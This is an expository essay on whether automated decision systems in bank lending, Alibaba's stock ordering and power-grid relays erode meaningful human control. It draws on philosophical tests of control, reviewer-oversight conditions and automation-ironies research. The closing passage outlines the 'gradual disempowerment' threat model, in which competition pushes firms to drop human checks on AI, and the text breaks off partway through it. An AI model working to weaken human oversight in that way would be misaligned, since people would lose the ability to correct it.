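# Do automated decision systems in finance, logistics and infrastructure erode meaningful human control?

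## How decisions move from operators to automated systems

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions, or recommends decisions that people normally follow, within one defined task, such as granting loans, ordering stock or disconnecting faulty power lines. Banks, retailers, grid companies and air traffic services run such systems. The operator is the employee who used to make the decision or who now supervises the software that makes it. The affected person is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant or courier.

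The software need not be artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers systems that run on fixed rules as well as systems that learn from data. The software also need not act alone. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) includes processes that only produce information on which a person then bases a decision, in whole or in part. Read loosely, that would include almost any credit report, so the words "normally follow" matter. The EDPS includes recommendations for a practical reason: an operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (an instance of automation bias) adds nothing to it, so the decision is effectively automated.

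Operators began turning into supervisors long before software could learn. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) dates the change to the mid-twentieth century, when factories started to run programmed machines. Engineers wrote the logic in advance and operators watched it run. Bank branches and buying departments now divide work the same way.

### A loan, a stock order and a power line

For most of the twentieth century, a loan officer read the application, often met the applicant, and decided whether to lend. Credit scoring, which uses the records of past borrowers to predict how likely a new one is to repay, has replaced much of that judgement. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how German banks now handle consumer loans of up to about one million euros, based on a roundtable of 13 experts and interviews with 19.

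A loan applicant fills in a form, online or at a branch. The bank's system rates the applicant using data the bank already holds, such as income, spending and account history. It adds a credit agency score, usually from the German company Schufa, based on missed payments, credit cards and current loans. The system then calculates the applicant's creditworthiness and displays the result as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the rules give no clear answer, so the case goes to a risk analyst, who can consider further criteria and decide largely independently of the system.

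*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the same project at Berlin's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), states more bluntly that front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the data is clear. They still use discretion in unusual cases. One adviser described a man whose severance payment would easily carry him through the ten months until his pension began. He had no income under the system's rules, so a person had to step in. Another remembered parents on parental leave whose mortgage seemed out of the question until a colleague said to process it by hand. The bankers whom Züger and colleagues interviewed insisted that people still make the decisions. That seems right for yellow cases, but interviews cannot show how many applications turn yellow or how often staff depart from a green or red light. Ten of the 19 interviewees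 also worked for lenders.

Staff have even less say in some lending decisions. Online lenders can give a business a lending decision within seconds, according to American Banker's *Building Business on Quick Lending Decisions*. Fintech Takes, a trade newsletter, reports that lenders have approved or declined $5,000 personal loans and $2,000 buy-now-pay-later purchases without meaningful human involvement for decades, because margins are too thin to pay for it.

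Human judgement had its own flaws, though. The World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014) presents a study of loan officers who worked with credit scores and received applications at random. One officer still approved larger loans than another at every level of credit quality, so how much an applicant could borrow depended partly on which officer handled the application.

Stock ordering shows a fuller handover. Tmall is an online shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, which also sells goods there itself. Human buyers used to decide what to reorder and how much, and they could ignore the software's recommendations. One buyer could manage thousands of products, many of which hardly ever sold, as the researcher Linwei Xin explains in Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes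 a system the company then tried, in which the software's recommendation was final. By November 2021, algorithms restocked more than half of Tmall's products, including all the slow sellers, and the number of products per buyer had fallen by 70%.

DeepStock replaced those earlier algorithms. It uses deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network improves its decisions by trial and error against a score. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, report that by October 2025 it placed orders for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall. That is over 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or more than a million product-warehouse pairs. Each pair typically comes up for review every four or seven days. The network takes in data on the product and its supplier, recent sales, coming promotions and even social media trends, and turns them into a target stock level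 *S*. The order *q* is whatever is missing:

*q* = max(*S* − *I*, 0)

Here *I* is the stock in the warehouse plus the stock already on its way. If the target is 500 units and 320 are in hand or in transit, the system orders 180. If 600 are in hand or in transit, it orders nothing. The network calculates the target by weighting five figures: recent and longer-term sales, near and more distant forecasts, and a constant. Xie and colleagues added this structure because networks free to output any quantity made obvious errors, such as large orders for products already plentiful.

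People chose what the network should optimise. Alibaba scores it on two measures, the share of days that end with a product sold out and the average time goods sit in the warehouse. In one set of tests, a 1% fall in the first counted for about as much as two days off the second. Staff enter business goals in the operations system, and these automatically become such weights. When the company rolled DeepStock out widely in April 2025, imported goods sat in the warehouse one day less, and domestic goods two days less, than in a simulation of the older algorithms, with no noticeable change in how often products sold out. Columbia Business School, where one of DeepStock's developers teaches, reports an estimated $50 million reduction in stock.

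In 2021 buyers still dealt with suppliers and managed the products whose prices and promotions changed often. DeepStock now covers every product. Xie and colleagues do not say whether a buyer can still overrule one of its orders.

Some decisions on a power grid must be made in a fraction of a second. When a tree touches a line and causes a short circuit, a relay (a device that monitors current and voltage) compares its readings with settings an engineer chose beforehand. If the readings fall outside them, the relay opens a circuit breaker and cuts off the line. The sequence typically takes around a tenth of a second. Attendants in early power stations did throw switches by hand, but fuses and relays are nearly as old as the grid, so automation hardly ever replaced a human decision for the fastest faults.

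Balancing is different because people used to do it. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and when it falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. Dispatchers used to watch a frequency meter and telephone power stations to ask for more or less output. Today the governors on generators respond within seconds, and a central program called automatic generation control sends power stations new targets every few seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset levels, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe, without control-room staff choosing which districts lose power first. The staff schedule reserves, reroute power when a line is close to overload, and restore supply after a failure.

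### Four ways a decision leaves the operator

Decisions on the power grid are automated because they have to be made faster than a person can intervene. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) puts airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers in the same class. These devices need careful design and testing beforehand, and monitoring of how they perform in use.

Stock ordering is automated because there are too many orders for people to check. A competent buyer could check any single order, and the order could easily wait an hour, but a million product-warehouse pairs, each due every four to seven days, require roughly 140,000 to 250,000 decisions a day. Small consumer loans are automated for much the same reason, since a reviewer (someone who checks individual outputs) costs too much relative to a few dollars of profit.

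Sometimes operators have enough time and a manageable number of decisions, but the decisions still move to the system because its output has become the default. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal power to replace the algorithm's output with their own decision. The EDPS lists the obstacles to doing so: heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and in some offices managers who discouraged or forbade it.

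The yellow light illustrates a fourth route, in which the operator sees only exceptions. This can be sensible, since it saves the analyst's attention for cases that need it, but the system selects the exceptions. If it gives a sound application a red light, the analyst never sees the file unless somebody at the front desk notices the mistake. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, because many have no way to do so even when their uncertainty is high. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes at length, identified a related difficulty. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then expects the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

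One system can combine several of these routes. In a German bank's loan process, the system gives the adviser a default decision and sends exceptions to the analyst.

### Towards whoever sets the thresholds

In the banks that Züger and colleagues studied, management made the rules for where green ends and yellow begins, and IT staff put them into the system. At Alibaba the corresponding choice is how much an empty shelf matters against a full warehouse, and on the grid it is the setting on a relay. These choices affect many more cases than an operator's ever did. A loan officer who grew stricter affected the applicants at one desk, but a bank that moves the line between yellow and red changes the outcome for every applicant near that line, probably without any of them knowing.

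The person who made the choice often works for a different company. Schufa calculates its score with its own system, using data from third parties such as mobile phone providers, and the score weighs heavily in the bank's recommendation. A bank manager can therefore rewrite the lending rules and still have no say over one of their main inputs. HIIG concludes that no person or institution involved has a complete overview of the process. The affected person may know even less about it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* mentions an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies, because an outside supplier owned the system and its workings counted as intellectual property.

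### Loops and levels

Three terms describe people's roles in such a system. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system as it acts by itself and can step in. A human in command sets the system's goals, limits and degree of autonomy but does not follow individual decisions. The risk analyst with a yellow case is in the loop, and a grid controller watching automatic balancing is on it. Alibaba's managers appear to be in command. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which restates definitions from the EU's expert group on AI, acknowledges that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

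The term "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. In computer science, it usually refers to someone who helps to train a model, for instance by correcting its mistakes. Züger and colleagues define it more broadly to include anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any point in a system's life. Their definition includes the Alibaba manager who sets a turnover goal, although that manager may never look at an order. This broader definition is reasonable because a rule set early in the process can affect decisions more than a person's final approval. But a company's promise of "a human in the loop" means very little unless the company says which definition it is using.

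In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied how people work with machines, drew up a finer scale with ten levels of automation, which Shneiderman reproduces. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one option, and at level five it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level six the human has a limited time to veto, and at level seven the computer acts and then reports what it did. At level ten it ignores the human. A loan adviser who confirms a green light works at about level five, while a relay that trips a line and then raises an alarm in the control room is at level seven.

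In aviation, the task of avoiding the ground has been moving up the automation scale. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes how cockpit alarms that warned pilots of approaching ground have been giving way to systems that take control and steer away if the pilot does not react. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) concludes from earlier research that higher levels of automation reduce the workload people feel but leave them less aware of the situation and more likely to miss a failure.

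A single number also doesn't show which part of the work has been automated. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank can automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the choice of action to an analyst.

Shneiderman has a more basic objection to the scale, which puts human control at one end and automation at the other, so that any increase in automation counts as a loss of human control. He would measure the two separately, because people who use lifts and digital cameras have a great deal of both. Experience with the electricity grid partly supports him. A dispatcher with automatic generation control holds the frequency far steadier than a dispatcher with a telephone could, but decides almost none of the individual adjustments. Whether the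 dispatcher has gained or lost control depends on whether control means getting the result one wants or making the decisions that lead to it.

### Why "is there a human?" is the wrong test

That ambiguity is largely why writers disagree about whether these systems erode meaningful human control. Some argue that people have lost control of the decisions. Others argue that control has moved to designers, managers, courts and regulators, or that operators never exercised it very well, as the loan officers' uneven generosity suggests.

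All three systems involve a human, so human involvement alone cannot show whether people have meaningful control. The adviser who passes on a red-light refusal has no authority to change it. The engineer who set a relay years ago takes no part when it trips, yet that engineer's judgement determines what happens. The EDPS says that adding a person does not in itself produce better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the person to deflect accountability. For oversight to work, in its view, the person needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the authority to use both, and the intention to prevent harm. Philosophers ask more broadly whether the system responds to the reasons of the people responsible for it, and whether someone who understood it can answer for what it did. Laws that require human oversight have to turn such ideas into duties that a bank or a grid company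 can carry out.

How much control is enough also depends on what is at stake. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where a decision puts people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. A family refused a mortgage may lose the house, while a warehouse with excess stock can order less the next week.

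## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Scholars and governments widely adopted the phrase, but the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant.

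Researchers have since proposed several tests of whether people control a particular system, and the tests can give different results. In one invented case, a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who has just lost a job, because it counts only regular income and not the severance payment that would easily cover the instalments. The bank requires a reviewer to confirm every refusal and allows about a minute for each. The reviewer glances at the file and confirms. In a second invented case, a tree falls on a power line and a relay cuts the line off within a tenth of a second, using settings that an engineer chose two years earlier. If the only test is whether a person approved the decision, the loan refusal counts as under human control and the relay's action does not.

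### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of how people control their own actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that led to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act otherwise would have made a difference in a wide enough range of situations. The process must also be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that a stranger outside needs help and still be unable to leave the house, so their behaviour does not respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are not their own.

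On this theory, people can be responsible even when their actions have outside causes, so handing a decision to a machine does not by itself end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. For the bank, that process includes the software, its rules and the reviewer.

Tracking, their version of responding to reasons, is the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people responsible for it. To make this precise they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know a fact only if they would have believed otherwise had the fact been otherwise. For any relevant fact *P*, two statements have to hold:

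- If *P* were true, the system would respond as *P* requires.
- If *P* were false, it would not respond that way.

These statements cover situations that never arise as well as those that do, because a system can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

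In the loan case, *P* is "the applicant can repay". *P* is true, but the software refuses the loan, and it would have done so whether the severance payment was ten thousand euros or a million. The reviewer is part of the system and could have corrected the error with more attention, but had only one minute and did not. So the bank's process does not track the ability to repay, even if most of its refusals happen to be right.

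The result changes if the relevant reasons belong to someone else. Suppose the bank's managers know about the severance problem and have decided that losing a few good customers costs less than longer reviews. The refusal then tracks the managers' reasons exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept results of this kind. In one of their examples, a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. They conclude that the attack satisfies both of their conditions, which is why the commander is culpable. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't rule out wrongdoing. Anyone applying the test to a bank must first decide whether lending should respond to the applicant's finances or to the bank's costs, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

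Tracing requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody satisfies the condition. The bank could easily be in the same position. Its developers know that the software ignores severance payments, but they think of the reviewer as the person who decides. The reviewer signs the refusal without knowing about the problem.

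Neither condition requires an operator to be present. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. People can also exercise control over a machine beforehand. Aircraft carry systems that swerve to avoid a collision, and pilots normally defer to them in a split-second emergency. A pilot who cannot prevent an accident may be responsible for not having checked earlier whether the system would allow it. If the pilot reasonably relied on engineers or inspectors who were careless, the responsibility is theirs. In the bank, the same reasoning shifts responsibility from the reviewer to the manager who set the one-minute limit.

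Tracking and tracing give engineers little idea of what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore translated them into four properties, using automated cars and hiring software as examples. One property is that designers should define a "moral operational design domain", the situations in which the system can and should operate. The bank might exclude applicants who are between jobs from automated decisions and send them to an adviser. Another is that people and software should have compatible representations of the task. A reviewer may think a refusal means that the applicant cannot repay, when the software has only found that the applicant resembles past borrowers who did not.

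Another property concerns the people in the system. Nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, or hold more authority than they have ability to use:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Finally, a record should link each action of the system to the human decisions behind it, and the people who made those decisions should have known what was morally at stake. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than tracing originally did, because an outsider must be able to inspect the links. They also accept that moral disagreement will leave the boundaries of any moral domain unclear. The bank does worst on the inequality, because its reviewer is responsible for the refusal and may have the authority to reverse it, but has no realistic ability to find out that it is wrong.

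### The reviewer's side of the screen

Tracing can succeed through anyone in the system's history. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look instead at the particular person whose job is to oversee the system. They use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do that, they argue, only under four conditions:

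- **Causal power:** the person can really change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

The reviewer has causal power only if rejecting the software's answer can change the outcome. If the bank sends the file back to the same software, which refuses it again, the reviewer has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still a real one, though. A reviewer who must write a report after each override can still override the software, but has a good reason to avoid doing so.

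The main problem in this case is lack of time. The reviewer can't discover in a minute how the software treats severance payments, and so lacks epistemic access. The reviewer may also have the wrong intentions if the bank pays a bonus for clearing files quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager has to find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them.

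Expert reviewers can struggle too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) used the same four conditions when they asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of students' work. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. These were design workshops, so they show how the task felt to participants but not how many errors they would miss in a real job.

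Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. Their summary is a small equation:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

A reviewer who could not have known about the error is therefore not morally responsible for missing it, even though the bank has their signature on the file.

### Gates and switches

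Being part of a decision is different from being able to correct it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a human's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without that human. The role is corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, change or replace them. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective human to a switch. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the role changes from constitutive to corrective between level five, where the human must approve a decision, and level six, where the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of role the human has, although the scale treats it as one more step towards automation.

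The bank's reviewer is a gate, because no refusal takes effect until the reviewer confirms it, however routine that confirmation has become. This does not make the reviewer an overseer, a term Baum and Laux reserve for someone who is ready and able to consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. An overseer in this sense works as a switch. The bank can therefore involve a human in every decision without having any oversight.

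One person can hold both roles, but it is hard to keep a critical distance from a process while also keeping it moving. Baum and Laux suggest adding someone at another level of the organisation who looks for patterns across many decisions. At the bank, that person might notice that almost everyone with a severance payment is refused, which no reviewer would see from a single file.

Baum and Laux keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" and define them by cause and effect. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) would rather avoid them for automated decision systems. A robot has a real loop because its sensors inform a controller, which sends instructions back to its motors, but a lending decision does not routinely return to the sources of its data. The paper defines "humanwashing" as using such phrases to make a system look good without disclosing its drawbacks. It recommends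 asking what effect the human has and what evidence supports that.

### The bank's control and the applicant's

These tests mostly concern people who design, run or supervise the system, but the applicant also has a stake in who controls the decision. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) examines why European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It identifies two separate worries in the European Commission's 1990 and 1992 drafts of an earlier law.

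The 1992 draft warned that decision-makers might give too much weight to the seemingly objective results of sophisticated software, and so abdicate their own responsibility. An organisation whose decision-makers do this loses control over its own decisions. The 1990 draft was concerned with the people being judged, who lose the capacity to influence decisions that matter to them if powerful institutions judge them only by their "data shadow". Lazcoz and de Hert argue that applicants should be able to take part by adding information, giving a view and contesting the result, though not that they should have the last word. This practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed is called contestability.

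A bank can restore its managers' control over lending decisions without restoring the applicant's influence, and the reverse is also possible. If its managers study a year of refusals, discover the severance problem and decide to accept it, they have regained control, but the applicant still has nobody to tell about the money. The bank could instead open an appeals desk that reverses this one refusal, while its managers remain unaware of why the software keeps refusing such people. Lazcoz and de Hert put more weight on the organisation's accountability than on the applicant's influence. They also argue that applicants can have influence only if there is a human on the organisation's side, which seems right, because applicants with new information need someone who can act on it.

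### A relay that nobody could have operated

The relay gives a different pattern of results.

| Test | Loan refusal | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved the decision | Yes | No |
| Tracking | No for the applicant's ability to repay; possibly yes for the bank's costs | Yes, as long as faults and heavy loads give different readings |
| Tracing | No | Yes, to the engineer |
| The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues | The reviewer knows too little | Nobody meets them during the fault; the engineer can meet them between faults |
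| Gate or switch | Gate, without oversight | Switch, used in advance |
| Organisation's control | Weak | Strong |
| Affected person's control | None | Hardly at issue |

A short circuit would push the current and voltage outside the engineer's settings, and the relay would cut off the line. Otherwise, the line would stay connected. The engineer wanted this, so the relay tracks the engineer's reasons. It tracks them imperfectly, because it cannot detect the fallen tree itself, and a very heavily loaded line can produce readings similar to those of a short circuit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this by accepting a reasonable threshold of reliability. The tracing condition is also met, provided the engineer understood the relay and knew that people would want an explanation if it cut off a hospital.

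Nobody has causal power over the relay during that tenth of a second, so on a strict reading of Sterz and colleagues, it is not under effective human oversight. However, they define oversight broadly enough to include adjusting a system's parameters. An engineer who reviews the settings every year has the time to understand them and the power to change them. The engineer can therefore oversee the relay effectively without being able to intervene in any particular disconnection.

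Baum and Laux discuss a close parallel, a car that brakes in an emergency faster than a driver could react. In their view, a person who can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand has a corrective role, which they call anticipatory, but only if somebody can observe how the system behaves and revise the thresholds. Otherwise, setting them is ordinary design. If the grid company installed the relay with settings that couldn't be changed, nobody would be on the loop in their sense, although tracing would still lead back to the engineer. Liu and Xu define meaningful human control as understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility together. The relay meets that definition only if changing the settings between faults counts as intervention.

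A household that loses power has no influence over the relay that cut it off, and nobody could hear its objections in a tenth of a second. The household can complain afterwards or ask regulators to change the rules. But the relay doesn't judge the household, so the Commission's worry about data shadows hardly applies.

The hurried reviewer does badly on almost every test except the crude one. The main disagreement is about whether the relay is under meaningful human control if people exercise that control only in advance.

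### When reasons do not settle the choice

Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons favour one answer. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that they often do not. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers in law and as a clarinettist. There may be good reasons for each, and neither may be better. The two are not exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary in one usually would not settle the choice, as it would if they were equal.

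Kozlovski's cases include business loans. Suppose a bank has enough money for one of two firms, a bakery with small, steady profits or a workshop that may grow quickly or fail. Software can choose between them by scoring them 71 and 69, but the two-point difference may not correspond to anything real. Kozlovski finds that three existing proposals for what a system should track do not adequately handle such choices. One is to track only good reasons, but good reasons often leave the choice open. Another is to confine the system to a moral operational design domain, which removes some reasons but can leave the rest unresolved. The third is to rank reasons on a numerical scale, which requires a unit of measurement that may not exist.

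Tracing is also weaker. If the software lists steady profits as the reason for choosing the bakery, the loan officer still does not know why the workshop's prospects counted for less, and so cannot fully answer for the choice.

Kozlovski leaves two replies for future research. Somebody could make the vague standard more precise, for example by deciding that a good business loan is one the borrower will probably repay within five years. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it, as a bank might by deciding to support new firms. Either way, people keep control only if a person makes the choice before the software tracks it, so it matters even more who sets the bank's criteria. The objection is also weaker where an explanation only has to rule out bad reasons. Kozlovski grants that an incomplete explanation may be enough for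 that, and it would be useful to a refused applicant who suspects discrimination.

### Whether earlier programming counts as control

Human control may also fail to solve the problems people want it to solve. Eggert (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, considers three worries about autonomous weapons: that they may not comply with the laws of war, that delegating killing to them may violate human dignity, and that nobody may be responsible for the wrongful harm they cause. Wilson and colleagues recognise all three worries in finance and aviation.

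Eggert responds to the worry about compliance by noting that lawful acts can still be wrong. A reviewer might ensure that every refusal is legal and still turn away people who would have repaid. A human decision does not guarantee respect for dignity either, since humans are capable of great cruelty. The loan officers whose generosity varied from one to the next are a much milder example. On responsibility, Eggert separates punishment from compensation. Punishment requires a culpable person, but states can owe reparations without one, and a bank could compensate a wrongly refused applicant without finding a guilty employee.

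In Eggert's view, human control can turn a harm caused by a machine into a human's failure to prevent it, but only if the human could have stepped in. Someone who programmed a weapon last month does not control it when it selects a target today. By that reasoning, the engineer does not control the relay, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count too much as human control.

They would reply that morally meaningful control need not be close in time to its effects. How convincing this is depends on how predictable the machine is. Eggert worries that it may be unclear why a weapon attacked one person and not another. An engineer can calculate which readings will trip a simple relay, so little remains to decide when the fault occurs. But the developers of a credit model trained on millions of past loans may be unable to say which applicants it will refuse, so their earlier work looks much less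 like control over each refusal.

### Blame without power

Putting a human into the process can also harm that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

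If the software turns out to have refused hundreds of sound applicants, the bank's reviewer is an obvious person to blame, because the reviewer's name is on every file. Kozlovski discusses a similar character, Herbert, a hiring executive who rejects a candidate because an accredited system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert cannot see its reasoning and justifiably believes it is fair. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, because he cannot explain it and it reveals nothing about his own values.

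Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that tracing encourages this kind of scapegoating, even though it requires a responsible person for every outcome. They want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and they warn that holding people legally responsible for what they don't really control is unfair and may be hard to enforce in court. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise say that the humans in a system should not be there as scapegoats. If the bank wants its reviewers to answer for refusals, it has to give them enough time and information to find mistakes. Otherwise the responsibility belongs with the managers who set the one-minute limit.

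Freeing reviewers from all accountability would also have a drawback. Sterz and colleagues expect people to pay closer attention when they have to explain their decisions, but warn that a reviewer may let a known error stand to avoid filing a report. A bank that requires reviewers to justify every override but not confirmations gives them a strong reason to confirm the system's decisions.

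## Arguments that control is lost and arguments that it is moved

Some writers expect people to lose control and others expect control to move elsewhere, but few on either side expect an employee to go on approving every decision. They disagree mostly about practical conditions. For example, a bank that gives its reviewers one minute per loan refusal could give them ten. Whether banks will do so as automated lending spreads depends on what the extra time costs and whether the reviewers still know how to judge a loan.

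### Skills that fade while the hard cases stay

The oldest argument for loss comes from process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong.
2. Taking over requires practised skill and a current picture of what the process is doing.
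3. An operator who only watches gets little practice and builds up no such picture.
4. Therefore the operator is worst prepared at the moment the plant most needs one.

Bainbridge argued that a long spell of watching an automated process can turn an experienced plant operator back into a novice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in very few steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time. Even motivated people also cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Meanwhile, the automatic controls may hide a growing fault by compensating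 for it until they no longer can.

In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the plants depended on skills that later operators would not have, and those later operators are now at work. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues described a similar change in finance, where traders now mostly set strategies and monitor the software that carries them out. The software may make many more trades while someone diagnoses a fault.

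The best reply comes from Bainbridge's own list of remedies. Operators can run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the plant can shut itself down. Where a failure happens too fast for anyone to respond, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Most of these remedies cost money, and the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training. The argument therefore shows that operators lose their ability to take over unless someone pays to maintain it, but not that the organisation must lose control.

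Bainbridge's argument also applies unevenly. A retailer can pause stock ordering for a day without much harm, and nobody could take over from a relay during a short circuit. Restoring power after a large blackout is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind, because it is rare, difficult and still partly manual. In the German banks, the risk analysts keep practising on yellow cases. But Bainbridge thought removing the easy parts of a job could make the hard parts harder, and an analyst who never sees a plainly sound application may gradually forget what one looks like.

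### The lender that keeps its checks

Suppose two online lenders use the same software, and one of them also pays people to check every refusal. That lender answers more slowly and has higher costs. Its reviewers approve some sound applicants the software refused, but if the profit on those loans doesn't cover the reviewers' wages, the lender must drop the checks or risk losing customers to its rival, so competition can reduce human control in the market even if nobody wants it to.

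In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as AI gets better at choosing investments and managing supply chains. They think strict human oversight could eventually make a company uncompetitive. They also cite a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which fully automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they close deals faster. A company with human checks would then also lose trading partners.

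In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of this. They argue that if a person must approve every action, then in most settings either the person will approve actions without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor will win. But they deny that competition must eliminate safety. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies once raced to cut spending on safety because other people bore the harm from accidents. Rules such as inspection and liability made the companies bear the consequences, and the races ended.

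Narayanan and Kapoor's recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think that safety caused much of the difference. Their comparison cannot establish that, because it covers only four companies and the lawsuits involving one of them, Tesla, were still running. It does show that a careless firm can lose its business. They admit that social media is a counterexample. A car crash is fairly easy to blame on a faulty product, but researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms have affected their users.

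Competition threatens human checks most in lending, especially for loans too small to cover the cost of a reviewer. When a bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid, its records contain no sign of the mistake because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. A retailer that stocks its warehouse badly loses money itself, so it has a reason to fix the error without a regulator. A grid company usually has no direct competitor, although its owners may still press it to save on staff.

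Kulveit and colleagues expect rules requiring human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a rule the more it costs them, and a country that insists on oversight may fall behind one that doesn't. Aviation is a counterexample so far. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its regulators have held AI to existing safety standards and can penalise companies that fall short.

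### Institutions that need people to run them

The main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* goes beyond competition between firms to the reasons institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to do the work, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them. Police officers can refuse an order. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

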